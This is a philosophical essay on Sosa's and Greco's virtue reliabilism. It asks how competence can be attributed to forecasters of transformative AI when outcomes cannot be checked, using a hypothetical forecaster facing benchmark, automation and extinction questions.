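# Competence-Based Virtue Reliabilism and the Attribution of Competence Without Outcome Feedback

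## What it means to judge a reasoner by competence

Virtue reliabilism is a theory of knowledge whose best-known defenders are Ernest Sosa and John Greco. They hold that a person knows something when she has a true belief and a reliable ability of hers produced it. Sosa usually calls such an ability a competence, meaning a disposition to succeed reliably at a kind of task in suitable conditions. Good eyesight and an archer's skill with a bow are both competences. Judging a reasoner by competence means considering how well she would do across the range of questions and circumstances that make up the competence's domain, not just the single answer she has given.

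Most examples in this literature come from domains where somebody can check the answers, as an optician can with a letter chart or an archer with a target. Forecasts about transformative AI (AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution) have no similar check. People still have to decide whose forecasts deserve weight, and when they call someone a good judge of these questions, they are attributing competence to her in the same sense.

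### The stopped clock

Philosophers long treated knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two situations in which someone has a justified true belief but, most philosophers agree, does not have knowledge. Bertrand Russell had already published a simpler case in *Human Knowledge* (1948), retold in Hetherington's *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018). A man reads 9:12 on a wall clock and correctly believes that it is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before.

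In Russell's example, a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know the time. Russell wanted the case only to refute the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, as Griffin (2015) notes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Griffin strengthens it by adding a repairer who has just returned the clock and assured the man that it works perfectly. The man now has a good reason for his true belief, but he still does not know the time.

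Suppose a man checks the time on a clock that stopped at 9:12, and he happens to look at 9:12. His belief is true, but at 9:30 he would have believed just as firmly that it was 9:12. A stopped clock with a twelve-hour dial shows the right minute twice a day, so someone who checked it at a random moment would have a 2 in 1,440 chance of being right. Reliabilists conclude from cases like this that a belief is good, as a belief, if its source tends to produce true beliefs.

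Goldman (1979) gives the classic statement of the view in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arguing that any account of justified belief must consider how the belief came about. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. His belief is unjustified even though the proposition could not have been false. Like Nelson's reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to falsehoods, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truths. The required share of truths is left vague, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it must be well above half and need not reach 100%. "Reliable" can refer to how often a process has in fact got things right, or to how often it would do so across other possible circumstances too. The two readings rarely give different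 results for eyesight, but they may for a way of thinking that somebody has used only a handful of times.

The clock example also raises a difficulty. Reading a clock on the wall is an excellent way to tell the time, but reading that particular clock is a hopeless way, and the man did both. Whether his method was reliable therefore depends on how we describe it. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief results from one particular process, which fits many broader and narrower descriptions, each with its own success rate, and reliabilists have not agreed on a rule for choosing among these descriptions.

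### From the process to the person

Sosa proposed locating the reliability in the believer. His 1980 paper, *The Raft and the Pyramid*, contains the idea only in its last few paragraphs. There, justification belongs first to a person's stable dispositions for forming beliefs, because they help her get to the truth, and a particular belief inherits its justification from the disposition that produced it. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* recounts that he added a qualification a year later. The disposition need only lead to truth when the person is in her normal state and surroundings, so seeing poorly in the dark does not count against her eyesight.

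A virtue epistemologist explains what is good about a belief by a quality of the believer, such as excellent eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* compares this to the way a virtue ethicist explains what is good about an act by the agent's kindness. Sosa calls a belief "apt" when it is true because of competence, and Greco speaks of the credit a knower earns for a success that comes from ability. Both tie competence to a range of tasks. Most people can tell at a glance that a figure is a triangle, but hardly anyone can recognize a dodecahedron that way. Sosa uses this example to show that good sight for one shape does not guarantee good sight for another.

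Defenders of the older, process-based view doubt that judging the person instead of the process changes much. If a competence is a general tendency to be right about some subject, they argue, it doesn't tell us whether a particular belief is any good, since a person who is usually right may have reached that belief by a terrible method. If it is a tendency to be right when using a certain method, it looks like a reliable process under another name. Sosa seems fairly comfortable with the second option, since eyesight is one of his stock examples. For anyone choosing between forecasters, the objection is mostly a useful warning that a reputation belongs to a person, who may not have used her usual methods for the forecast in question.

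The philosopher John Turri makes a more radical objection, denying that knowledge requires reliability at all. In experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue epistemology, people attributed knowledge at similar rates, around 80%, whether the believer in the story was right 10% or 90% of the time. The finding concerns beliefs from perception and memory, and it may well be correct about the everyday word "know". It matters less in practice, because someone who must act on one of two forecasts has good reason to care which forecaster is right nine times in ten, whatever "know" requires.

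The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes the field's two main schools. Reliabilists assess faculties and skills, while responsibilists assess traits of intellectual character such as carefulness, honesty and open-mindedness.

### Having a competence and attributing one

In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. One day Norman comes to believe, without any evidence, that the President is in New York City. BonJour found it obvious that Norman's belief is not justified, while a simple reliabilist seems committed to saying that it is. The dispute continues, but both sides accept that Norman has the ability even though neither he nor anyone around him is in a position to say so.

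Alston argued in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* that being justified in a belief differs from being justified in believing that one is justified, and that several well-known philosophers had confused the two. Keith Lehrer, for example, had argued that a person who sees something red cannot justifiably conclude that it is red unless he knows that the conditions are standard and that he himself is normal. Alston agreed that the conditions must be standard and the observer normal, but denied that the observer must know this. The observer needs that knowledge only if he wants to defend the further claim that his belief was justified. Goldman's theory rests on a similar separation, since he leaves open whether a person with a justified belief knows that it is justified. Having a competence is likewise different from there being grounds to attribute it. A person can be competent even if nobody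 has grounds to think so, and a long lucky streak can give everybody good grounds to attribute a competence that does not exist.

It also matters who attributes the competence. Alston complained that the philosopher Bruce Aune had set out to explain what justifies a speaker but had instead explained what would justify "us" in accepting the speaker's claim. An outsider normally starts from results. In Goldman's example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can reasonably conclude that she has a technique that works, even though he could not describe it in any detail. Goldman also suggested that people extend such verdicts to cases they have not watched by keeping a rough mental list of belief-forming methods that have worked well and another of methods that have worked badly. They judge a new case by whether it is on one of the lists or resembles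 something there. That would explain the reaction to Norman, whose power sounds like extrasensory perception, which most people have on the bad list.

The person herself has access to more, since she can often retrace her own reasoning. But however sincere she is, if she checks her judgments only against other judgments she made in the same way, she is in the position of Roxanne, a driver in an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without any reason to think it accurate. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as another time the gauge was right. After enough of these she declares the gauge reliable, though nothing she did could have shown it to be wrong. Henry avoids this problem because he can see the ball miss.

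### One forecaster and three questions

A hypothetical forecaster follows AI closely and states her views as credences, which are degrees of confidence given as probabilities. Her three questions are also hypothetical.

The milestone question is whether an AI system will pass a named benchmark, a standardized test of what such systems can do, by the end of next year. Outcome feedback, meaning information that reaches the judge or her assessors about whether her judgment was right, comes soon. If a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, nobody can tell from that day alone whether he is any good, because scoring forecasts takes a long series of them. But milestone questions come up often, so assessors can collect a series over time, and someone who forecasts milestones can learn from her mistakes along the way.

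The transition question is whether AI will have automated most of today's research work by 2035. This question will also be answered eventually, though somebody will have to decide what counts as "most" and as "research work". The answer will come years after anyone planning a career or a research budget would have used her forecast, and a single late result gives her little chance to correct her methods and try again.

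On the extinction question, the forecaster gives a 3% probability that AI will have caused human extinction by 2100. If that happens, nobody will be left to receive the feedback. If it doesn't, the people of 2100 will know, but the forecaster will probably be dead, and humanity's survival would hardly help them assess her, because she and rivals who put extinction at 0.1% and 30% all thought survival more likely than not.

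Now suppose she has done very well on milestone questions for several years. That success may not be good evidence for the 3%, even though it can seem to be.

### Two obstacles

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from research traditions that many people saw as opposed, one known for exposing the errors of intuition and the other for studying how experienced professionals decide. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed that assessing an intuitive judgment requires asking how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Their conclusion does not automatically apply to a forecast about 2100, which may rest on explicit argument instead of intuition. But it distinguishes two questions that people tend to conflate when they say that nobody can be an expert on the future of AI.

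One obstacle is that the domain is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein thought medicine and firefighting fairly predictable, and long-range political events effectively unpredictable. The consequences of transformative AI might turn out to be quite regular, but nobody has enough experience with them to know which of these they will resemble. The generality problem also returns here in practical form. The forecaster's 3% estimate can be classed as forecasting, as forecasting technology, or as forecasting a catastrophe without precedent. She may be good at the first without being good at the last, so outsiders who judge by resemblance do not know which of their lists she belongs on.

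The other obstacle is that outcomes are missing for the judgments that matter most. This can happen even in familiar settings. Recruiters and admissions officers typically never see how their choices perform, according to *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes on decision making. Outcomes can also be available in unfamiliar settings. Doctors in the first weeks of a new epidemic may learn within days whether a patient recovered, but have little idea which of their established rules of thumb still hold.

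The obstacles interact. Decision makers learn from experience only if the feedback is prompt and accurate, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. So people would not learn from outcomes in an unpredictable domain, however many they saw.

Unfamiliarity bears first on whether the forecaster has the competence, since a skill she built up on benchmarks may not be a disposition to succeed at questions about extinction. As Norman's case shows, missing outcomes don't take away an ability she already has, though they make it harder to acquire one. They do remove the ordinary ground on which she or anyone else could attribute it to her. The remedies also differ. A university could assess its admissions officers by finding out what became of the applicants they turned away, but no such follow-up is possible for extinction.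 A good theory of how the new domain works, or a convincing argument that it resembles an old one, would help with unfamiliarity, and either could in principle be available long before 2100.

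## Sosa's account of belief that is true because of competence

Sosa treats a judgment as an attempt. Someone who considers a question and affirms an answer is trying to get it right, much as an archer tries to hit a target. Interviewed about this comparison in Marshall's *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), Sosa explained that an attempt is better as an attempt if it succeeds, if it is competent, and if it succeeds through competence rather than sheer luck.

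Sosa separates these standards from whether an attempt does any good. An assassin may shoot an arrow superbly and thereby commit a horrible murder. Similarly, an alarming forecast about AI might prompt useful precautions, but that would not make it a better prediction.

### The archer and the two gusts

A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it manifests the archer's skill. A shot can be accurate without being adroit, as when a beginner hits the bull's-eye with his eyes shut, or adroit without being accurate, as when an expert shoots well but a gust blows the arrow off target.

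Suppose an expert archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back and into the target. The shot is accurate, and it is adroit because she released the arrow skillfully, but she hit the target by luck. Sosa therefore calls a shot apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Greco uses this example in a review of *Epistemic Explanations*, Sosa's 2021 book, to show that a shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt.

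The same definitions apply to belief. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if a competence of the believer produced it, and apt if it is true because a competence produced it. Sosa (2010) points out in *Replies to My Critics* that a belief can be true and competent without being knowledge. The man who trusts the repairer in Griffin's version of the stopped clock is much like the archer with the two gusts, since his belief is true only because he looked at the right minute.

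Sosa finds the idea in Aristotle, who observed that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under someone else's supervision. To be proficient in grammar, she must produce it from her own knowledge of grammar. Supervision raises a separate problem because someone's competence is at work, but it may not be hers. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa imagines an archery expert guiding a beginner's hands. The beginner may decide when to let go of the string, so the shot would not happen without him. But if he has no influence on the arrow's direction or on how far back he draws it, he contributes nothing to the shot's accuracy.

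A belief is apt only if the believer's competence helps explain why it is true, and not just why she holds it. Sosa thinks a small contribution is enough, as when a receiver shares the credit for a touchdown with the quarterback and the linesmen. If someone repeats a well-informed colleague's forecast about AI and it comes true, she might earn a little credit for understanding the colleague correctly. But it would be a mistake to treat her as an independent judge of the question.

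### Skill, shape and situation

Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, discuss the account of competence in Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015). A person can have a competence she is not using, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Competences also come in degrees, and a disposition that succeeds too rarely does not count as one, though there is no single threshold. In their example, a competent archer hits the bull's-eye every second time.

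A competence can be reliable without being impressive, though. An archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away will almost never miss, but Sosa says her competence is poor because it is so narrow. Similarly, a forecaster who answers only the questions that nearly everyone gets right may have an excellent record but little ability.

Sosa divides a competence into three parts, which he calls seat (or skill), shape and situation. For a driver, the seat is her innermost skill, the lasting dispositions that go into driving well. She is in good shape if she is awake and sober. Her situation is good if she is on a sound road in good weather. A driver with all three has a complete competence. If she falls asleep at home, she loses the complete competence for the night, but she is still a skilled driver in the sense that matters to someone hiring a chauffeur.

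Shape and skill are both conditions of the person, but Buhr and colleagues defend separating them with the case of a drunk archer. His skill took years of training to acquire, yet he only has to sober up to shoot well again, so it makes more sense to say that he kept the skill and could not use it than that he lost it. Situation, by contrast, lies outside the person. Sosa says that bad light takes away a person's complete competence to tell colours but leaves her good eyesight intact, even if she makes many mistakes in that light.

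The word "competent" can therefore refer to the innermost skill, to the skill of someone in good shape, or to complete competence, which also requires a good situation. Someone arguing that a famous scientist is competent to judge the future of AI can easily move from evidence of her skill to a claim of complete competence without showing that her situation is good.

Sosa also needs to specify which shapes and situations count. Someone's sight might be reliable in dim red light after two glasses of wine, but nobody treats that as the test of good eyesight. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa answered in a 2010 paper that the relevant conditions depend partly on where a society values good performance. People care about seeing well when they are sober and alert and the light is good, so eyesight is a competence relative to those conditions. This works well for old and common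 activities. But no society has had much reason to settle the normal conditions for forecasting human extinction, so people who disagree about whether a forecaster was well placed may partly be disagreeing about what "well placed" means.

### From normal surroundings to the theory of attempts

Sosa already had most of this structure in 1981, when he mentioned the normal state and surroundings that later became shape and situation. His definition of aptness changed more. Fernández (2010), in *Aptness and Safety*, notes that in Sosa's papers of the late 1980s an apt belief was something close to one formed through a reliable virtue. *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) added that the truth of the belief must be attributable to the competence. A belief that resembled the shot with two gusts would presumably have counted as apt under the older definition.

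In the 2007 book Sosa also stopped requiring that knowledge be safe. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. He dropped the requirement because dreams are so common that a person who sees a fire could easily have been dreaming of one instead. If knowledge had to be safe, even ordinary perception might fail to provide it. Sosa decided that a success through competence in suitable conditions is apt even if the competence or the conditions could easily have been missing. He later compared this to a baseball player who makes a superb catch under floodlights that, unknown to him, could have failed at any moment, and who deserves full credit because the lights stayed on.

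Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, agrees with Sosa about sport. In his example, an archer picks a target at random, not knowing that force fields protect all the others. She could easily have missed, but nothing interfered with her shot, and it was apt. Pritchard disagrees with Sosa about beliefs that could just as easily have been false, as in the well-known case of a real barn among fakes, because he thinks that knowledge has to be safe even if an achievement does not.

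In Sosa's own hardest case, a woman sees a red surface in white light and believes that it is red. A hidden joker controls both the surface and the light, and he could just as easily have shown her a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa says that her belief is apt because she used good colour vision in good light, although she cannot tell that it is apt. To explain such cases, he had added the requirement that a true belief is attributable to a competence only if the competence, exercised in those conditions, would not too easily have produced a false belief. Fernández objects that this seems to bring back the safety requirement that Sosa had just abandoned.

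Sosa can reasonably reply by holding the conditions fixed. In good light, the woman's colour vision will not often mislead her. The joker threatens the light, and with it her complete competence, but not her reliability in good light. So the theory retains a limited kind of safety. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* formulates it as the requirement that the belief be true in close alternatives where the person forms it with the same skill and in similar shape and situation. The reply works only if one can say which circumstances belong to the situation, which is easy enough for the light in a room but much harder for a forecast.

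*Judgment and Agency* focused the theory more on deliberate thought. A quiz contestant who guesses aims for a true answer, but someone who makes a judgment in Sosa's sense, such as his expert oncologist, aims for an answer that is true through competence. Sosa also developed a higher grade, full aptness, for attempts that succeed because the person is guided by a competent assessment of her own chances. *Epistemic Explanations* presents the theory as one about attempts in general and adds an account of the background conditions that a person may take for granted. The definition of an apt belief has stayed much the same since 2007.

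### What "because" means

The word "because" is central to that definition, but Pritchard complains that Sosa did not say in 2007 how to understand it. Pritchard thinks the natural reading is that a belief is true because of a competence when the competence is the best explanation of why it is true. Greco reads the phrase this way, and Sosa seems to in places. But Sosa confirmed to Pritchard in conversation that he meant something quite different, involving the idea of a power.

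It is not enough for the competence to be one of the causes of the success. The archer's skill is among the causes of her hit even when there are two gusts, because if she had aimed badly, the same gusts would have carried the arrow somewhere else. Sosa accepts this and says that a success can derive from a competence by luck, so the competence has to cause the success in the right way. According to Hazlett's summary in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, Sosa holds that this happens when the success manifests the competence. Sosa uses the same idea in *Mind-World Relations* (2015) to explain perception and intentional action as well as knowledge.

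When someone drops a wine glass and it shatters, the shattering manifests a disposition of the glass, its fragility. Suppose instead that a man who hates fragile things smashes the glass with a sledgehammer. Its fragility still helped cause the breaking, since he would have left a sturdy mug alone. But the breaking does not manifest that fragility, because such a hard blow would have broken almost anything.

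Manifestation and best explanation usually coincide, but they can differ. If a chess grandmaster beats a beginner, the best explanation of her win may be that her opponent had only just learned the rules, but the win still manifests her skill. Similarly, a forecaster could reason well to a conclusion that most people in the field had already reached, and the best explanation of her being right might be that the question was easy. The best explanation also tends to depend on who wants to know. Someone who runs the range with the force fields may be most interested in the archer's luck in choosing her target, while her coach is interested in her technique.

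For these reasons manifestation seems the better account of what aptness is, but it is less helpful for detecting aptness. People recognize the shattering of a dropped glass as a manifestation of fragility because they have seen what happens to fragile things and to sturdy ones. Someone who had only ever seen one object break would struggle to tell whether it was fragile or the blow was exceptionally hard.

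### The three forecasts

Sosa's structure also applies to the hypothetical forecaster and her questions about a benchmark next year, research work in 2035 and extinction by 2100. To keep the parallel with the archer, suppose she answers each question yes or no, since it is harder to say what would count as success for a probability such as 3%.

Her shape is the easiest part to inspect. When she makes a forecast, whether about extinction or the benchmark, her assessors can find out whether she is sober, rested and has had enough time to think. It is less obvious which facts about her shape matter. People know that drink impairs driving because drunk drivers crash more often. With enough benchmark forecasts, assessors could likewise compare the accuracy of those she made when tired with that of those she made when fresh. For extinction, they have to assume that what impairs reasoning elsewhere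 also impairs it here. That assumption is plausible for tiredness but more doubtful for fear, which might make her jump to conclusions or might make her unusually thorough.

Her situation includes her evidence and, more importantly, whether that evidence is a good guide to the answer. This can be harder to check than the state of a road, which a driver can usually see. For the benchmark, assessors can look at the scores of earlier systems and check on older benchmarks how well early scores predicted later ones. For the research question, they can see what she knows about the work AI does now, but not whether present trends are a good guide to 2035. For extinction, they can read every argument she relies on and still not know whether arguments of that type tend to lead to true conclusions about such events.

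The woman looking at the red surface had no way of checking the light, but it was good, and that was enough for her belief to be apt. Similarly, the forecaster's evidence about extinction may be an equally good guide even if nobody can tell. She may therefore have a complete competence, although assessors cannot say that she does because they cannot inspect her situation.

Forecasts also differ from glances at a coloured surface because much can happen between the judgment and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster says that AI will have automated most research work by 2035, because computing power has grown steadily. A war then stops the production of advanced chips for several years, but shortly before 2035 an unforeseen discovery makes up for the delay. Her reasoning may have been excellent, but her forecast came true by luck, like the shot of Sosa's archer when one gust blows the arrow off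 course and a second blows it back. Anyone who looked only at the result would give her credit for it. To judge whether her forecast was apt, her assessors would have to know how the result came about and compare that with her reasons.

When most people call her a good forecaster, they mean her innermost skill, which nobody can inspect directly. An archer reveals this kind of skill by shooting repeatedly while in good shape and in a good situation. Assessors can observe the forecaster doing something similar with benchmarks, but hardly with the research question and not at all with extinction. Her successes with benchmarks are evidence that she is skilled at forecasting benchmarks, but Sosa's structure does not settle whether she uses the same skill when she makes forecasts about 2035 or 2100.

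Assessing one part also depends on what is known about the others. A spectator who sees an archer miss in calm weather infers that she lacks skill, or perhaps that she is ill, but he infers very little if she misses in a storm. Similarly, a failed forecast can count against a forecaster's skill only if her assessors have some idea whether her situation was good, and for long-range forecasts they often do not.

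### Before the outcome

A spectator who knows the archer can call her shot adroit while the arrow is still in the air, but he has to wait to call it apt, because aptness requires a hit. Likewise, until the outcome of a forecast is known, we can at most call the forecast adroit. Some philosophers think that a statement about 2035 is already true or false. If they are right, a forecast about 2035 may already be accurate, but nobody is yet in a position to say that it is.

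This is a minor inconvenience for the benchmark, lasting a year or so, but for extinction it is permanent for today's assessors. If the forecaster says that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100 and she is right, people living in 2100 could call her forecast apt if they could also rule out luck. People who have to decide now whether to rely on her can call it adroit at most.

To call a forecast adroit is to say that it manifests a competence, so the speaker needs some ground for believing that the competence exists. When a gust makes an expert archer miss, spectators can still recognize a skilful shot because they have learned what one looks like by seeing her, or other archers with the same stance and release, hit the target many times in still air. If outcomes are the only ground available, nobody can justifiably call an extinction forecast adroit, even though this is weaker praise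 than calling it true because of competence.

The difficulty remains even if the forecaster reflects carefully. Sosa told Marshall that people absorb much of their common sense from the surrounding culture without reasoning their way to it, and that they absorb superstition and bias the same way. Someone deeply committed to a superstition might keep it even after long reflection. In his view, a competence differs from a superstition because it is reliable enough. A confident view about where AI is heading, absorbed from colleagues over several years, could be either, and might feel the same to the person who holds it.

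Sosa's example of a swimmer lost at sea suggests a weaker claim that a defender of the forecaster could make. The swimmer cannot see land and must choose among 360 equally promising directions. If he picks one, keeps to it and reaches the shore, Sosa says his guess was minimally competent and his success apt to a small extent, since at least he did not swim in circles. Buhr and colleagues find this puzzling because Sosa introduced aptness to exclude success by luck. They think he does not need this extra grade of aptness, and that verdicts about aptness depend on how one describes the performance.

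Their point about description seems right. It was sensible to swim in a straight line, but the swimmer could only guess which line to take. A forecaster who avoids contradicting herself and considers several arguments about extinction may well have a similar competence. But a rival who reasons just as carefully towards the opposite answer has it too, so this competence gives an outsider no reason to prefer her forecast to his.

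## Greco's account of knowledge as success from ability

Like Sosa, John Greco holds that knowledge is a kind of success, but he explains the link between ability and truth differently. In *Knowledge as success from ability*, the first chapter of *Achieving Knowledge*, Greco (2010) treats knowing as one example of succeeding through ability instead of luck. He does not offer this as a traditional analysis, which would list conditions that all cases of knowledge, and only those cases, meet.

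Greco (2010), in *The nature of knowledge*, gives a formula on which a person S knows that p if and only if S believes the truth about p because an intellectual ability produced S's belief. "Because" marks a causal explanation. When S knows that p, the fact that S believed from ability explains why S has a true belief.

Suppose an office worker often sees her colleague Nogot driving a Ford, and he has shown her the sale papers. She concludes that someone in her office owns a Ford. The car belongs to Nogot's sister and he forged the papers, but another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford. She holds the belief because of her reasoning about Nogot, but it is true because of Havit's car. As Turri (2011) summarizes Greco's view in *Manifest Failure*, knowledge is true belief for which the believer deserves intellectual credit, and people in the office worker's position deserve none.

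### Result, conditions and environment

The formula depends on what counts as an ability. Greco's definition, quoted in Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, makes every ability relative to a result R, conditions C and an environment E. A person has the ability if she has a high rate of success in achieving R across the relevantly close possible worlds in which she is in C and in E. Close worlds are ways things could have been that are not very different from how they are.

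A review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* describes the baseball player Derek Jeter as Greco's model of a skilled person. For a batter, R is getting a hit. C might require that he is awake, uninjured and facing a pitch with a bat in his hands, and E might be a well-lit ballpark in ordinary weather. The close worlds then include those where the pitch is a little faster or lower than it actually was, but not those where the game is played in the dark. C and E correspond roughly to what Sosa calls shape and situation.

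The required success rate depends on the task. Even excellent batters get a hit in only about three of every ten official attempts, and Jeter counts as skilled because he did better than most professionals. For belief, the reviewer takes Greco to require reaching the truth in a sufficiently high proportion of cases.

In everyday speech people are often less demanding. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that the sprinter Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. They also cite Anthony Kenny's view that a single performance might prove the ability to push one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope. This looser standard works for feats that hardly anyone could perform by luck. But a forecast can usually be correct by luck, since someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing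 a coin is right half the time.

Vetter raises a further problem for Greco, whom she reads as holding, roughly, that to be able to do something is to be disposed to succeed whenever one does it. But nobody can raise an arm without the arm going up, so on this reading a patient in a coma would be able to raise her arm, since she would succeed if she raised it. Vetter directs the objection at actions, and she allows that the account includes skills like archery and simple cognitive abilities like perception. The objection still bears on how to fill in C, because if the conditions already guarantee success, the ability is trivial and everybody has it.

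### Strange and fleeting processes

An intellectual ability requires more than a high rate of success. Greco (2010), in *The problem of strange and fleeting processes*, imagines someone with a rare brain lesion that reliably causes her to believe that she has a brain lesion. Even if the process is perfectly reliable, it does not seem to give her knowledge of the lesion. Fleeting clairvoyance raises the same problem, since someone could be reliable for an afternoon without having what we would call an ability.

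Greco responds by requiring that the process belong to the person's cognitive character. He and Daniel Breyer describe this character as a causally integrated system of mechanisms that are all aimed at truth. According to Palermos, Greco was the first to discuss such integration in epistemology, though only in passing. Eyesight is integrated in this sense because people discount a strange sight when it conflicts with what they remember or what others tell them. By contrast, the patient would presumably keep the belief produced by the lesion even if a scan seemed to show a healthy brain.

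Greco and Breyer extend the idea to clairvoyants and people with implanted devices, arguing that such people do not own the beliefs their lucky powers give them. Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, calls this defence of reliabilism persuasive but opposes it. If Greco and Breyer are right, BonJour's clairvoyant Norman has a reliable power that is not yet an intellectual ability of his. The same would be true of a person whose hunches about AI kept coming true but were unconnected to her other beliefs about AI.

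A review of *Achieving Knowledge* adapts one of Sosa's thought experiments into a harder case. Kidnappers have heard that a few people from one region of Canada can recognize gold-bearing rock in the dark. They lower a man into a mine at night and tell him to fill a sack with the right rocks. He has no idea how to choose, so he follows his hunches. The shaft then collapses, and he dies without learning whether he chose correctly. He had the ability, and every rock in the sack contained gold.

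This man succeeded because of an ability, so if he also believed that each rock contained gold, Greco's formula seems to imply that he knew it. The reviewer doubts that such knowledge would be worth much to someone who wants assurance that he is right. Greco could answer that the man's awareness of how rare the power is undermines his claim to knowledge, but the reviewer notes that Greco elsewhere makes it quite hard for evidence to undermine such a claim. Nobody could have attributed the ability to the man without opening the sack.

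### Credit and salience

Every success has many causes. If a guest knocks over a candle and the house burns down, the fire also depends on the oxygen in the air and on the owner's decision not to build entirely in brick, but people still say the candle caused it. The reviewer uses this example to explain how Greco separates the believer's ability from everything else that helped make her belief true.

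In Greco's earlier account, a person deserves credit for a true belief when her reliable abilities are the most salient part of the explanation of why she has it. A cause is salient if it stands out from the others, which depends on what is normal and what people want to know. For example, engineers investigating a fire in a chamber they had tried to keep free of oxygen would probably blame the oxygen. Greco has conceded Robert Shope's point that parts of the account leave it unclear what to say about certain cases. Shope worried mainly about how to divide salience among the causes.

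### The barn among fakes

Goldman published the best-known test case in 1976. A driver sees a barn in a field and believes it is a barn. She is right, but farmers have filled the surrounding fields with façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and she happens to be looking at the only real one.

Greco denies that she knows. The reviewer suggests two explanations that fit his account. In that neighbourhood, looking from the road would usually give her a false belief, so relative to that environment she lacks the ability to recognize barns. It is also natural to say that she has a true belief mainly because she was lucky to look at the real barn, so her luck is more salient than her eyesight.

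Sosa disagrees because he thinks the façades, like the joker who could have changed the light, are a threat that never affected the driver's performance. Her belief is therefore apt, and she has the basic kind of knowledge he calls animal knowledge. Greco treats the façades as part of the environment that determines whether she has the relevant ability.

Most epistemologists share Greco's verdict, but he needs to say how large the environment is. If the neighbourhood contains one real barn and 19 façades, the driver would correctly identify 5% of the buildings she might have looked at. She would be right every time if the environment were just the field in front of her, and nearly every time if it were the whole country. Greco lets practical concerns settle such choices, and these may be the concerns of the believer, the person assessing her or somebody else, depending on whose decision is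 at stake. Someone who wants to buy a barn in that neighbourhood should not rely on the driver's glance, but someone making a rough count of barns across the country could.

This answer is sensible if, as Greco thinks, one purpose of the concept of knowledge is to identify good sources of information. But a high success rate may not be what people want from a source. The reviewer imagines a county with one façade among 99 real barns. The driver is right 99% of the time there, yet she is no better at telling a barn from a façade than before. Greco sometimes describes the ability to recognize barns as an ability to discriminate, and the reviewer worries that this would rule out too much knowledge. Most people can't tell a genuine twenty-dollar bill from an excellent counterfeit, but when they are handed a genuine one, they seem to know that they have received twenty dollars.

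### The visitor to Chicago

Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns beliefs based on what other people say. Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in Chicago all her life, tells him correctly that the tower is two blocks east, and he believes her. Lackey thinks that Morris now knows where the tower is but deserves very little credit for his true belief, because the passer-by's familiarity with the city explains why it is true.

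Another defender of the credit view, Wayne Riggs, denies that Morris knows, because accepting whatever a random stranger says is a terrible practice. Greco argues that Morris does know, provided that he is good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones, because his success is partly due to that ability. Greco adds that credit can be shared, so someone whose own efforts and abilities are appropriately involved in a success deserves credit for it even if other people's contributions were outstanding.

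Lackey replies that Morris's ability to judge speakers is either too weak to earn him credit for his true belief or stronger than most people's. He would not have asked a toddler or believed someone who told him that the tower was in France, but this hardly explains why he formed a true belief about its exact location. He also could not have told the resident from a convincing liar. Few of us could do better with a stranger on a plane who says she is a nurse named Amanda. If knowledge required being able to tell the difference, we would know much less from others than we think.

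Lackey allows that credit can be shared, but she objects that any share small enough for Morris to earn will also go to people who lack knowledge. The driver's eyesight contributes far more to her true belief than Morris contributes to his, yet Greco gives the credit to Morris. In another of Lackey's examples, a student, Isabella, spends three days on a long mathematical proof. One night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign, and the next night adds one elsewhere. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She did nearly all the work, so she surely deserves part of the credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

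According to Kelp's *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (2017), Pritchard charges that getting a true belief because of ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge. Kelp rejects several existing replies and then develops his own. Earlier, *John Greco on the Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2013) objected that Greco's book does not specify how far a person's abilities must be involved.

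Greco had already changed his account by then. In *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology*, Greco (2012) reviews several ways of understanding what it means for a success to be attributable to ability and finds none adequate. He proposes instead that the ability must contribute to the true belief in a way that would regularly serve relevant informational needs. These include people's actual needs in the situation and needs that are typical or likely elsewhere.

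The proposal makes credit depend on how the ability contributed rather than how much. Morris can earn credit although he did little, because asking a local adult for directions would regularly help visitors find places. Isabella did a great deal but doesn't earn credit, because working from a page that somebody else keeps altering would not regularly lead to true theorems. Nor does the driver, because glancing from the road would not regularly help people who need to identify barns in that neighbourhood. This seems a clear improvement on the appeal to salience. Its weakness is that "regularly" requires a range of similar cases, which somebody still has to specify.

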